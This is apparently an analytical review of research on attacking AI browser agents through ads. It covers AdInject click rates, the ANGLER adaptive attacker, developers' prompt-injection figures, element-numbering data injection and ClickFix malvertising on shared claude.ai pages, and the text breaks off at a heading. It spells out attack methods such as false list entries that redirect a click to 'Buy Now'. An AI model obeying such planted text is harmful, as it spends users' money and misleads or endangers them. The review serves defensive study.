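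A common ad size, 300 by 250 pixels, covers 8.1% of a 1280 by 720 screen, which is close to the default in the test. It covers 3.6% of a 1920 by 1080 screen, which is nearer to the small version. Whether a standard ad would have reproduced the high or the low figure could therefore have depended on the size of the agent's browser window.

The banner result matters more than the pop-up result for a newspaper's site, where most ads are banners. The ad text described the banner as blocking the task. This was visibly false, because a banner doesn't cover the content, but the agent still clicked it in 77.3% of tasks. The sidebar figure includes some pop-ups, because the researchers used a pop-up wherever a site had no sidebar.

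How an agent receives the page can also affect whether it recognises an ad. *SusBench* (2025) tested agents of that year on deceptive page designs, including ads disguised as working buttons. Agents that saw only screenshots avoided these ads more often than agents built on Browser Use with Gemini or Claude, with a gap of almost 40%. Browser Use draws a box around each clickable element, and in some cases the box included the fake button but left out the small word "Advertisement" beside it. But when pop-up ads had a close button that was hard to see, the Browser Use agents, which also received the page's HTML, found the button more easily than screenshot agents or people did.

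### Three levels of warning

Wang and colleagues tested warnings added to the agent's prompt as a defence. The mildest told the agent to focus on its goal and not to be influenced by irrelevant content. A stronger one told it not to be influenced by ads or to interact with them. The strongest added that it should especially not click the "Close AD" button. They placed each warning either beside the user's request or in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. They ran the tests on VisualWebArena using GPT-4o, with the accessibility tree and a screenshot as input.

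| Warning | Clicked, warning beside the user's request | Clicked, warning in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Ignore irrelevant content | 93.5% | 94.0% |
| Ignore ads and don't interact with them | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| The same, and don't click "Close AD" | 56.9% | 89.4% |

Surprisingly, the agent still clicked in more than nine out of ten tasks with the middle warning, even though the warning mentioned ads and the ad was labeled as an advertisement. The most likely reason is that GPT-4o didn't treat closing an ad as interacting with it, just as a person told to ignore ads might still close one that is in the way. Only the warning that named the button contradicted this interpretation, and it had a substantial effect only when placed next to the user's request.

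A developer can't rely on a warning like this, because it requires knowing the attacker's wording in advance, and the attacker can simply change the text on the button. Zhang and colleagues had found the same problem. Telling agents to ignore pop-ups did nothing in their tests. Telling them also to ignore instructions to click lowered GPT-4 Turbo's rate with screenshots from 93.3% to 52.0%, but left GPT-4o's rate on the websites almost unchanged, at 60.2%. A reminder at every step worked better, but the attack regained some of its success when the researchers slightly changed the pop-up's wording.

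Neither study tested the stronger defences now in use, such as training the model against these attacks, running a separate classifier over the page, or having a second model check each action. The attacks' high success rates despite warnings show that prompts were a weak defence for GPT-4o, but not that the problem could not be fixed.

### How realistic the ad was

The *AdInject* researchers set up their own ad server instead of buying an ad. They used Chrome's developer tools to run a script that wrote the ad into each page the agent's browser opened, so the first three of the five steps were certain to succeed. The paper's subtitle describes the attacks as "real-world", and *Ads for Agents* (2026), a study of services that supply ads to AI agents, states as fact that attackers can buy such ads through ordinary ad delivery.

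No ad network reviewed the text. A network could reasonably have refused the ad, because it looks like a site warning and its close button doesn't work, and Google's *Misleading ad design* rule forbids both. To support the view that networks review ads leniently, Wang and colleagues cite older work, including malvertising studies by Li and colleagues and by Nettersheim and colleagues, which looked for malware and not for false statements. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that content moderation could be a significant hurdle. But Google has approved ads that imitated system windows, so its rule might not have kept this ad out.

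The ad may also be too long for the formats open to a new advertiser, since its main sentence is about 150 characters and the fitted version is several times longer. The attacker could put the words in an uploaded image instead, but then only agents that use screenshots would receive them.

AdInject wrote its ad into the page, so the attack also didn't depend on agents reading frames from other origins. Half of the configurations in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's test didn't read such frames. The AdInject ad appeared in the accessibility tree as part of the site, so in this respect it was more like a native ad than a banner from an exchange.

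The default layout was a pop-up, which reputable sites have reason to avoid. The industry's Better Ads Standards disallow pop-ups on desktop sites, according to PPC Land's *coalition for better ads* (2026). Since 2018, Chrome has filtered ads on sites that repeatedly break such standards, according to Chromium Blog's *Building a Better World Wide Web* (2019). An attacker could therefore hardly count on buying a pop-up on a large newspaper's site.

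The ad also got more chances than a real one would, because it appeared on every new page until the agent clicked it. A real advertiser wins only some of the auctions as a reader moves through a site. This makes little difference for GPT-4o, which usually clicked almost at once. Claude 3.7 with Set-of-Marks took an average of 8.5 steps to click, so its rate of 53.2% per task would have been lower if the ad had been shown only once.

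Finally, the agents were research programs with no safeguards around the model, such as requests for confirmation or checks on where a link leads.

Each of these objections lowers the chance that a purchased copy of this ad would have harmed a user in 2025, and together they make it impossible to estimate that chance from the published rates. They are weaker against the narrower finding that a few static words, written without any knowledge of the user, could get the agents of the time to click. The banner results address the objection about pop-ups, at least for GPT-4o. Much of the objection about frames does not apply to the agents that worked from screenshots alone, because an ad in a frame and an ad written into the page look the same in a picture. On the OSWorld website tasks, those agents clicked in 94.9% of cases with GPT-4o, 42.3% with Claude 3.5 and 35.9% with Claude 3.7.

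The finding about wording also holds up, because the five ads in that comparison reached the agents in the same way and any flaw in the delivery affected them all alike. An ad review filter trained on known prompt injections would look for commands to override instructions, but such commands got no clicks in these tests. The text that did get clicks contained no such command and would have been easier to catch under ordinary rules against deceiving people, if someone enforced them.

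The models are the most dated part of the study, and repeating the work on newer ones wouldn't be expensive. Wang and colleagues published their code, and all the experiments took about $2,000 in model fees and 200 hours on one machine.

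## Attacks on 2026 models, from the click to the completed harm

In an October 2026 study, Huang and colleagues examined what happens after an agent clicks a deceptive ad. They built REEF, a benchmark of test sites and attack cases, and ANGLER, an automated attacker that works through them. When the agent stopped, programs checked what had changed on the site, so the study measures the last of the five steps from purchase to harm as well as the agent's decision to click.

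### Nine simulated sites

The sites imitate Coursera, Facebook, GitHub, Headspace, JD, Skyscanner, Slack, Walmart and YouTube. They contain invented users and content, and the researchers reset them before every run. The agent gets an ordinary task on one site, and the attacker tries to make it do something else there, such as send a message, change an account setting or buy something. Combining 326 of these attacker goals with different tasks and ways of delivering the attack gives 8,316 cases.

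The attacker can deliver an attack in five ways. One is to add text to the user's own request, which an ad buyer could never do. The other four leave the request alone and put text on the page:

- in ordinary content, such as a forum post
- in a pop-up
- in a notice beside the normal page, typically claiming that something is out of date
- in an ad slot, as a promoted card or a corner ad

The ads offer a shortcut or an assistant for the user's task. All four page attacks can have two stages. The attacker first tries to get the agent to click a button or link, then uses text on the next page to try to make it finish what the attacker wants.

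One program checks whether the agent completed the user's task. Another checks whether the attacker's goal is met when the agent stops, and a third checks whether the agent has undone a harmful change it made earlier. For example, the attack would not count as a success if the agent sent the attacker's message and then deleted it.

The attack success rate here is the share of runs in which the attacker's aim is in effect when the run ends. Dividing it by the engagement rate, which counts only clicks, gives a rough chance that a click leads to success. It is rough because an agent can occasionally do what the attacker wants without clicking, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in 2.2% of the runs with ordinary page text.

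Success doesn't always mean harm, either. In 108 of the 326 aims, about a third, the attacker only wants the agent to end up on a particular page. Another 70 involve publishing something, 55 a transaction, 51 an account setting and 42 some smaller action. The researchers don't break the ad results down by aim, so the success rates below include an unknown share of agents that only ended up on the wrong page.

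### How the attacker learns

ANGLER first tries the possible combinations of task and attack type. It then picks an earlier attempt to improve, often one in which the agent did what the attacker wanted but later undid it. A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, rewrites the attempt according to where it failed. If the agent never saw the attack, the model changes the attack's position or timing. If the agent saw it but didn't click, the model changes the wording or appearance. If the agent clicked but went no further, the model changes the text on the next page.

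ANGLER produces several new versions this way and chooses between them with two statistical models, whose estimates it multiplies:

estimated chance of success = estimated chance of a click × estimated chance of success after a click

ANGLER estimates the last two factors in the chain from purchase to harm, which are the chance that the agent clicks and the chance that a click leads to harm. It updates the first estimate after every run and the second only after runs in which the agent clicked. It also adds some randomness to both estimates, so that it sometimes tries a version it has little data on.

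Across eight models and all five kinds of attack, ANGLER succeeded in 20.4% of runs. An attacker that chose at random from the same kinds of attack succeeded in 15.2%. ANGLER did better on average against every model, but the gain on any one model may be partly luck. In three full evaluations on Qwen3-VL, ANGLER's success rate was 14.6%, 12.1% and 11.0%. The random attacker's rate on the same model was 11.6%.

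### Ad results by model

ANGLER had 100 runs per site, or 900 per model, divided among the five kinds of attack. The agents received the accessibility tree and a screenshot at each step. The table gives the results for ads alone, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Agent clicked the ad | Attacker succeeded | Success per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 55.9% | 38.1% | 68% |
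| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 29.3% | 52% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 34.8% | 14.1% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.0% | 8.3% | 14% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 54.3% | 6.6% | 12% |
| Qwen3-VL | 15.0% | 1.7% | 11% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0% |
| All runs | 34.6% | 13.9% | 40% |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked about equally often, but the attacker succeeded more than three times as often with GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually clicked but then stopped before completing what the attacker wanted. An old click rate such as AdInject's, taken alone, can therefore overstate the harm several times over, by an amount that depends on the model.

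Claude Sonnet's click rate fell from 58.0% in version 4.5, released in September 2025, to 1.8% in version 5.5. But newer models are not always more resistant. GLM-5V-Turbo, a 2026 model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, was easier to exploit with ads than GPT-4o, which is two years older. An agent built on a cheap recent model may be only about as resistant as one built on a 2024 model.

Attacks could still succeed despite the two zeros. If a fifth of each model's 900 runs were ads, zero successes in 180 independent runs would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 1.7%. ANGLER also had almost no evidence about what works after the click, because the agents clicked in fewer than one run in 25. A more patient attacker might eventually find something that works, but would start from a much lower success rate than in 2025.

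Nearly all successful attacks on the study's two most resistant models came from text added to the user's request, which worked in 32.5% of runs on GPT-6.1 Sol and 39.8% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The overall attack success rates for these models, 9.7% and 15.2%, are therefore weak evidence of how well attacks through ads work.

### Ads compared with pop-ups and ordinary text

Over all models, ads were the least successful of the four page attacks, though not by much.

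| Attack | Agent clicked | Attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Notice beside the page | 47.0% | 17.8% |
| Pop-up | 52.4% | 17.1% |
| Ordinary page text | 25.8% | 15.9% |
| Ad | 34.6% | 13.9% |

These totals are a rough guide because ANGLER chose which kind of page attack to use, so each kind may have been tested on a different mix of models. Models also differ in which attacks work best on them. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, the notice succeeded in 24.5% of runs and the ad in 8.3%. Against GLM-5V-Turbo, the ad succeeded slightly more often than any other page attack.

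Agents clicked least often on links in ordinary text, but about 60% of those clicks led to a successful attack, compared with a third of clicks on pop-ups. An agent that follows a link in a forum post may already have accepted the post's story, whereas one that clicks a pop-up may only be trying to close it. Huang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the ordinary-text result may be a better guide to native ads, which resemble the publisher's own content, than the result for ads in a marked slot is.

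Attacks also seem to succeed less often when the harm takes more steps after the click. On the Skyscanner copy, 36 of the 41 aims take at least ten actions, and on the Facebook copy none do. GPT-4o clicked the planted link in 70.7% of runs with page attacks on Skyscanner and 81.6% on Facebook. But ANGLER's overall success rate with GPT-4o, including attacks on the user's request, was 20% on Skyscanner and 59% on Facebook. An ad can probably bring about a one-click harm, such as following an account, much more easily than a purchase that takes several screens.

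### How the test differs from a bought ad

Several features of the test favoured the attacker. No ad network reviewed the ads, and the site displayed them itself, so the agents didn't have to read a frame from another origin. ANGLER's rewriting model also had access to the user's request. This could be a large advantage, because the 2024 pop-ups worked far less well on websites when they were written without the user's request. The agents had no safeguards around the model, such as a second model to check each action or a confirmation step before a purchase.

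ANGLER also got feedback after each run on whether the agent had clicked and whether the site had changed. An ad buyer gets less, because his ad account reports how often the ad appeared and how many clicks it got, without separating agents from people. On his own landing page he could recognise some agents and watch what they did, but he couldn't see what happened on the newspaper's site or in the user's email. He could get round much of this by running the same agent on his own copy of the page, which would give him the same feedback as ANGLER, but he would still have to guess which tasks real users give their agents.

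The agents could not leave the task site, which may have made the attacks harder. No ad could lead to the attacker's own page, so the second stage of each attack appeared on another page of the same site. A real advertiser would control the whole landing page and could imitate a login screen or offer a download. But the restriction may also have helped the attacker, because the test agent was still on the site where the harm was supposed to happen. A real agent on the landing page would have to go back to Slack or Walmart to do the same damage, and a browser such as Chrome would check whether the new site fitted the task before opening it.

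Because of these differences, the 29.3% for GPT-4o is not an estimate of what a bought ad would achieve. The low figures for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are a better guide to real ads, because most of the differences helped the attacker and his ads still drew few clicks. The main difference that did not help him is the missing landing page, but an agent that clicks in fewer than 4% of runs would rarely reach one.

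### What developers publish about their own browsers

AI developers also test their models against prompt injection and publish some of the results in system cards, the reports they release with new models. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 has the most detailed browser figures. The test has 129 web environments, which Anthropic says it never used in training. Professional testers wrote the attacks, and the attacker gets ten attempts in each environment, 1,290 in total. Anthropic selected environments in which the agent always sees the attack, and a program checks whether the attack succeeded.

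Anthropic ran each model without safeguards and again in "auto mode", its strictest setting. Auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions and a scanner that flags suspicious page content before the model acts on it. The table gives results with extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it acts.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Environments with any success, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode |
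|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

More capable models aren't always more resistant. Mythos 5 is a much stronger model than Sonnet 5, but without safeguards attackers succeeded against it about 30 times as often. Safeguards removed nearly all of that difference, and with them attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 only once in 1,290 attempts. Developers who connect a Claude model to their own browser software may have to supply such safeguards themselves, and their results could be much closer to those without safeguards than to those with them.

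Many users of Anthropic's own products have a level of protection between the two columns. Anthropic says that Claude Cowork, the product it used for the test, always runs the scanner, even outside auto mode, but it reports no browser result for the scanner alone. In its separate test on coding tasks, the scanner alone cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%, so the scanner helps, but much of the protection may still depend on the classifier.

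Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the 129 environments contains an ad, but its post on prompt injection defences lists advertisements among the places where a browser agent can meet malicious instructions. The post also reports an older test in which an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment. Attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone and 1.9% with the improved safeguards that Anthropic had then. The old and new tests use different attacks, so comparing their rates doesn't show how much the models improved.

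An ad campaign could still succeed occasionally even though none of the 1,290 attempts did. If those attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate would be 0.23%, close to the 0.2% chance of harm per ad read in the worked example, which uses invented numbers. If only the 129 environments were independent, the limit would be 2.3%. An advertiser's chance of success is probably well below either limit, because professional testers wrote these attacks and refined them against the model, and the agent was certain to see them.

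Other developers publish less about browsers. In its coverage of the Opus 4.8 card, VentureBeat reported that other developers don't break down their injection results by where the attack appears. *OpenAI system card*, a summary by the software vendor Tabbit, gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores of 1.000 for injections through connected services, 0.910 for those in search results and function calls, and 0.98 for asking the user to confirm financial actions. None of these scores is specific to web pages or ads. Google's account of Chrome's defences gives no success rates.

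Anthropic's card compares different developers' models on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with government institutes and several AI developers. Its 28 scenarios cover coding, operating a computer and using tools, and its attacks had already worked on several models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the rates rose to 2.0% and 20.0%. Anthropic is reporting on a competitor, and OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, which did very well in ANGLER.

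Opus 5 is no longer Anthropic's newest model either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the November card for its successors, which again covers prompt injection in agents. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Planting false data instead of instructions

All the attacks so far try to persuade the model to do something the user didn't ask for. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim et al., July 2026) describes a method that leaves the user's task unchanged and falsifies the information the agent uses to carry it out.

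One attack on web agents exploits the numbered list of page elements that many harnesses give the model. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the reviews on a shop's product page. The attacker has posted a review containing text that imitates a list entry for a "Read More" button, with the number of the real "Buy Now" button. The model selects that number to read the rest of the review. The harness looks up the number in its own records and clicks "Buy Now", although the model never decided to buy anything.

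The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, the open-source web agent Nanobrowser, and Google's Antigravity, a coding tool that can also browse. Claude in Chrome asked the user for permission to click but named the website, not the button, so even a careful user could not have spotted the trick. The attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gave elements random identifiers that an attacker couldn't predict. The researchers reported the problems to all the developers, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged them.

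The researchers also tested six models directly by giving them lists of page elements that contained a false entry and asking, for example, for the number of the "Submit" button. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini gave the attacker's answer every time, Gemini 3 Flash 93.3% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 60.0%, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro 33.3% each. The test was small and measured wrong answers, not completed purchases. With random identifiers that the attacker hadn't guessed, the rate fell to zero for all six models.

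Defences against ordinary injections did poorly. In a simulated office and banking environment with GPT-5.2 as the agent, planted instructions succeeded in 0.2% of 935 attacks and planted data in 49.1% of 108. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, flagged about a third of the planted instructions and none of the planted data. A safeguard that checks each action against the user's request let through 94 of the 108 data attacks, because the agent's actions still appeared to fit the request. Only a system that strictly tracked the source of every piece of data stopped all 108, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

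These results show a gap in the evidence that newer models resist ads. In ANGLER, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ignored ads that tried to attract them. But a model deceived by planted data doesn't identify that data as an ad, so training it to ignore ads may not help. The models Choi and colleagues tested date from late 2025, though, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

### Whether planted data would fit in an ad

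Choi and colleagues planted their data in reviews, comments, emails and chat messages, but didn't test ads. A false entry takes only a few words, so it would fit in the headline or description of an ordinary text ad more easily than AdInject's long notice. With GPT-5.2, the success rate fell from 100% to between 20% and 53% when the researchers used the wrong punctuation in the list, so an ad network that removes line breaks or unusual characters could also weaken the attack.

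The text would also have to reach the model as part of the list, which rules out image banners and frames that the agent sees only as pictures. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's test, the Claude extension seemed to see frames from other origins only as pictures, so an ordinary display ad would probably fail against that extension, one of the products in which the attack worked. A native ad that a script writes into the publisher's page would be a better way to deliver the text.

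The hardest part for an ad buyer is predicting which number the agent will assign to the button it is meant to press. Someone who posts a review knows which page it will appear on and can load that page in the same agent to look up the number of the "Buy Now" button. An ad may appear on thousands of pages, each with a different number of elements, and the count can change when the user is logged in or another ad loads above it. The attacker would have to buy space on one site with a very regular layout. The page would also need a button worth pressing, which a shop's product pages have and most newspaper articles lack.

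Ad review might catch such an ad because its text would look like stray code. But the ad would contain no instruction to an AI and no claim about the product, so a filter for either could miss it. Browser makers can fix this more reliably by numbering page elements at random, as Atlas did. This takes almost no work and doesn't depend on anyone recognising the ad.

Random numbering doesn't stop an attacker from adding a false item to a list that the agent reads as a whole. In the simulated office, where the researchers put random codes in the field names, data attacks still succeeded 28.7% of the time. Many of the successful attacks added a false item, such as an invented transaction that the agent included in a total. An ad could do something similar without knowing any numbers, by imitating a headline or a reader's comment. An agent summarising the day's news might then report the advertiser's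 invention as the newspaper's own story. That would mislead the user without giving the attacker control of the agent, but native ads seem well able to do it.

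## Sponsored search results and product listings

Advertisers bid on search keywords such as "hiking boots", and a matching search can show the ad as a sponsored result, a paid entry with a small label that usually appears above the ordinary results. A Google search ad has headlines of up to 30 characters each and description lines of up to 90. The advertiser writes this text and chooses the link but controls little else.

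The text fields in a sponsored search result leave hardly any room for an instruction. AdInject's main sentence wouldn't fit in any one of them. But the link is more useful to an attacker than the link in a display ad, because an agent opens a results page to follow a link. The attacker can write an ordinary-looking ad and put the instruction on the landing page.

An advertiser who bids on "download claude code" also knows roughly what the user wants, which was the knowledge that mattered most in the pop-up study.

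Google also puts its text ads directly in the results page, so, like native ads, they would get past a filter that blocks frames but not past most ad blockers.

### Malicious search ads aimed at people

For years, criminals have used search ads to send people to malicious sites. The FBI's *Cyber Criminals Impersonating Brands Using Search Engine Advertisement Services to Defraud Users* (December 2022) warns about ads bought under web addresses that resemble those of real businesses. The ads appeared at the top of search results and led to copies of the businesses' sites, which hosted ransomware or stole logins. The FBI's *Cyber Criminals Impersonating Employee Self-Service Websites to Steal Victim Information and Funds* (April 2025) warns about search ads that imitated the sites where employees manage their pay and benefits.

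By 2026 AI software had become a common lure. Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* describes a Google Ads campaign that the security company tracked from 8 April to 14 June 2026. At first the ads led to fake download pages for Claude, ChatGPT's coding tool Codex, Perplexity and other products. The attackers hosted these pages on GitLab Pages, a free service whose addresses many security filters trust, where they used 92 host names and replaced them quickly.

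On 6 May the attackers began using Anthropic's own site, claude.ai, where users can publish conversations at a public address. They published conversations made to look like installation guides from Apple Support, then bought ads that linked to them. A person who searched for "claude download" could click a sponsored result, arrive at the real claude.ai and read instructions to open the Mac's Terminal, a program that runs typed commands, and paste in a line of text. That line fetched a script that stopped if it found a Russian keyboard setting. Otherwise the script installed MacSync, an infostealer that takes saved passwords, browser cookies, server login keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

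From 21 May, all the traffic that Trend Micro observed went to claude.ai, through at least 61 shared conversations and 33 new Google ad campaigns. Anthropic banned the accounts and disabled the conversations after Trend Micro reported them.

Trend Micro reports more than 2,000 victims, but its weekly figures add up to 2,530 "traffic hits", which appear to be visits, not infections. Its researchers also couldn't reproduce the sponsored results, although the URLs that people visited contained Google's campaign numbers. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* does describe a real victim of the method, who searched for Claude on Mac, clicked a sponsored result and followed the instructions in a shared Claude conversation that posed as an Apple Support guide.

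Other attackers did much the same with ChatGPT. Maharaj (2026), in *LLMShare*, describes search ads that led to a page on the real chatgpt.com. The attacker had used ChatGPT's tool for displaying code to display a fake notice that the site was too busy, with a button to download the desktop app. The button opened a copy of OpenAI's download page on another domain, which showed automated scanners an unrelated company's site. Palmer (2026) reports in *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT* that Huntress found another campaign in September that targeted people searching Google for ChatGPT. Keverenge (2026) reports in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people into installing malware* that the bait was a chatbot called "Plus 5.6", which the attackers had built with ChatGPT's feature for custom bots.

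Some attackers ran their ads through registered companies. Bitdefender's *Windows and macOS Malware Spreads via Fake “Claude Code” Google Ads* attributes one campaign to an account that attackers had probably taken over from a Malaysian business. In late 2025, a verified advertiser ran about 400 ads for a fake version of the ChatGPT Atlas browser, according to Graphika's *Malicious Commands*. An Estonian company with no significant revenue or employees was behind the account.

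### The same ads in front of an agent

All the victims in these reports were people, but the method may also work well on agents because they can fall for it without abandoning their task. An agent that obeys a display ad beside a news article has to do something its user never mentioned. But if a user tells an agent to install Claude Code, it will look for a page with an installation command, and the attacker's page supplies one, so a safeguard such as Chrome's critic might find nothing wrong.

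Chrome's check on new sites should catch some lookalike addresses, but it would help much less against a page on claude.ai. A careful model could still notice that official instructions don't belong in a shared conversation, or refuse to run a command whose contents it can't read. The security companies that reported these campaigns didn't test how agents would respond, so the likelihood of either response is unknown.

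The risk depends largely on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that can only click and type in a browser can't paste anything into Terminal, though it might download a file or enter a password. A coding agent routinely runs commands. 404 Media's *A Top Google Search Result for Claude Plugins Was Planted by Hackers* describes a reader who searched for "github plugin claude code" while trying to fix a login problem with the coding tool. The top result was a sponsored link to a site that had recently contained malicious code. An agent working on the same problem could easily have run the same search.

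People who delegate a search to an agent lose the chance to spot a deceptive result themselves. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) points out that users no longer inspect the raw results and rely on the agent's judgement of them. The agent then has to look for the "Sponsored" label and read the address before clicking.

In the worked example, the attacker spent nearly all his money showing a display ad for boots to people, but search advertisers usually pay only when someone clicks. An attacker whose landing page already steals from people can cover the cost of the clicks that way, and anything he gains from agents is extra. Search ads could therefore harm agents even if nobody set out to attack them. However, some of these attackers use cloaking to hide the malicious page from suspected bots, which would protect an agent running in a data centre more than one in the user's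 own browser.

### Which agents meet sponsored results

An agent can search through a search service or in a browser. A search service returns a list of titles, addresses and extracts as data. No results page opens, so the ads on it never load, and a paid entry reaches the model only if the service includes one in the list. If the agent opens a results page in a browser, the ads load with the rest of the page. All eight browser configurations that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested read the text of the outer page, which is where Google's search ads are. One product may use both methods, for example a search service to answer a question and the browser to make a purchase.

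*Ads for Agents* measures how often services that agents call directly return ads. Many of these services use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. In November 2026 the researchers sent harmless queries to tools on tens of thousands of public MCP servers and looked for paid content in the replies. They confirmed ads from 226 servers and estimate that about 0.56% of the servers in their sampling frame return them. They couldn't test servers that require a login, which may include many of the large commercial ones.

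An attacker would currently find little ad space to buy on these servers. Of the 5,163 ads that the researchers could trace, the servers' operators had inserted at least 54%, mostly as affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission on sales. Only 4% demonstrably came from other services or third-party content, and the source of the rest was unclear. Attackers could get more opportunities to buy ads, because the researchers also found 173 ad networks that sell space to reach agents or the users of chat apps.

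An agent would have trouble avoiding such ads if they became common. Only 9.3% of the ads carried an explicit label such as "Sponsored", and 64.9% of the links hid where they led. EasyList, which many ad blockers use, matched 4.5% of them, so a blocker that relies on it would miss nearly all the ads that arrive through these tools.

### How agents treat ordinary ads

An attacker who relies on a link needs the agent to choose it over the ordinary results beside it. AdInject's coffee ad drew no clicks, but the agents in that test weren't looking for coffee, and ads that match the task draw far more.

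Stöckl and Nitu (2025), in *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?*, built a mock hotel booking site in German with a banner ad, a sponsored hotel and a grid of ordinary listings. They gave AI agents ten tasks, such as booking a romantic holiday for a couple, and ran each task ten times. The agents were OpenAI's Operator and the Browser Use framework with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.0 Flash. In a second version of the site, the banner was a picture with a clickable button over it. The table gives clicks per 100 runs.

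| Agent | Text banner | Sponsored hotel | Picture banner | Sponsored hotel beside picture banner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59 | 12 | 18 | 44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 0 | 27 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29 | 3 | 47 | 4 |
| Operator | 47 | 20 | not reported | not reported |

Most of the clicks led to bookings. GPT-4o completed 56 bookings from its 59 clicks on the text banner, and Claude completed 51. But the experiment had no version of the site without ads, and some of the agents would probably have booked the same hotel anyway. Most of the tasks asked for something romantic, the banner offered a discount on a romantic stay in Paris, and the hotel also appeared in the ordinary grid.

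In a smaller comparison, Stöckl and Nitu tested the ad's wording separately from the rest of the page. They added the words "Valentine's Day" to the picture of the sponsored hotel and repeated the two tasks that mentioned the day, for 20 runs per agent. Operator then chose that hotel twelve times, Claude eight, GPT-4o three and Gemini two. Before the change, GPT-4o had chosen it once and the others never had. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an advertiser can influence some agents by repeating the user's words, as search advertisers routinely do. Explicit limits had a stronger effect. When the task asked for a cheap hotel, the agents using Browser Use chose the cheapest one in at least 90% of runs.

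Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, isolated the effect of the "Sponsored" label itself. They built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. The agent received a screenshot and had to buy one. Across eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, the researchers randomly changed the positions, labels, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and recorded more than 3,700 choices by each of three models. They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product has a score U and the probability that the agent picks product j is

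P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k)

where the sum runs over all eight products. A label or a better position adds a fixed amount to the score or subtracts one. The table shows what happens to a product that the agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time. The columns for the top row are calculated from the published estimates, with everything else unchanged.

| Model | "Sponsored" label | Top row instead of bottom | Top row and "Sponsored" label | "Overall Pick" label |
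|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 27.4% | 24.8% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 24.0% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 42.6% |

Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini all slightly penalized products labeled as sponsored. But advertisers also buy a position, and for Claude and GPT-4.1 the benefit of that position far outweighed the penalty. For Gemini, the two nearly cancelled out. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a ranked list of data like one a search service might return. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

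The wording of a listing also affected purchases. When the researchers had another AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing any features, the product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but the best raised the share by 23.6 points. Because the rewrites invented no features, ad reviewers would have no reason to object to them.

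The mock shop is only a rough guide to how agents treat a search results page, because it had no product pages, the agents made a single choice, and every product was genuine. An agent that sees the real claude.ai listed just below a lookalike has a reason to avoid the lookalike's ad. The shopping agents had no such reason to avoid an ad, and neither would an agent that saw the ad attackers ran for a page on claude.ai itself.

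*Ads for Agents* summarises two later studies that tested labels. *Advertising to Agents* (2026), which examined how models choose between tools, also found that a "Sponsored" label makes a tool less likely to be chosen. Wadi and Ma (2026) found that this penalty shrinks when the agent's standing instructions say it works for a booking platform. An agent supplied by a shop may therefore be less wary of the shop's ads than an agent supplied by a browser maker.

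It isn't clear how often the newest models would click a sponsored result. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ignored nearly all the ads in ANGLER, but those ads offered things the user hadn't asked for. A model can learn to ignore such offers and still click a paid link to what it was told to find.

### Ads inside AI assistants

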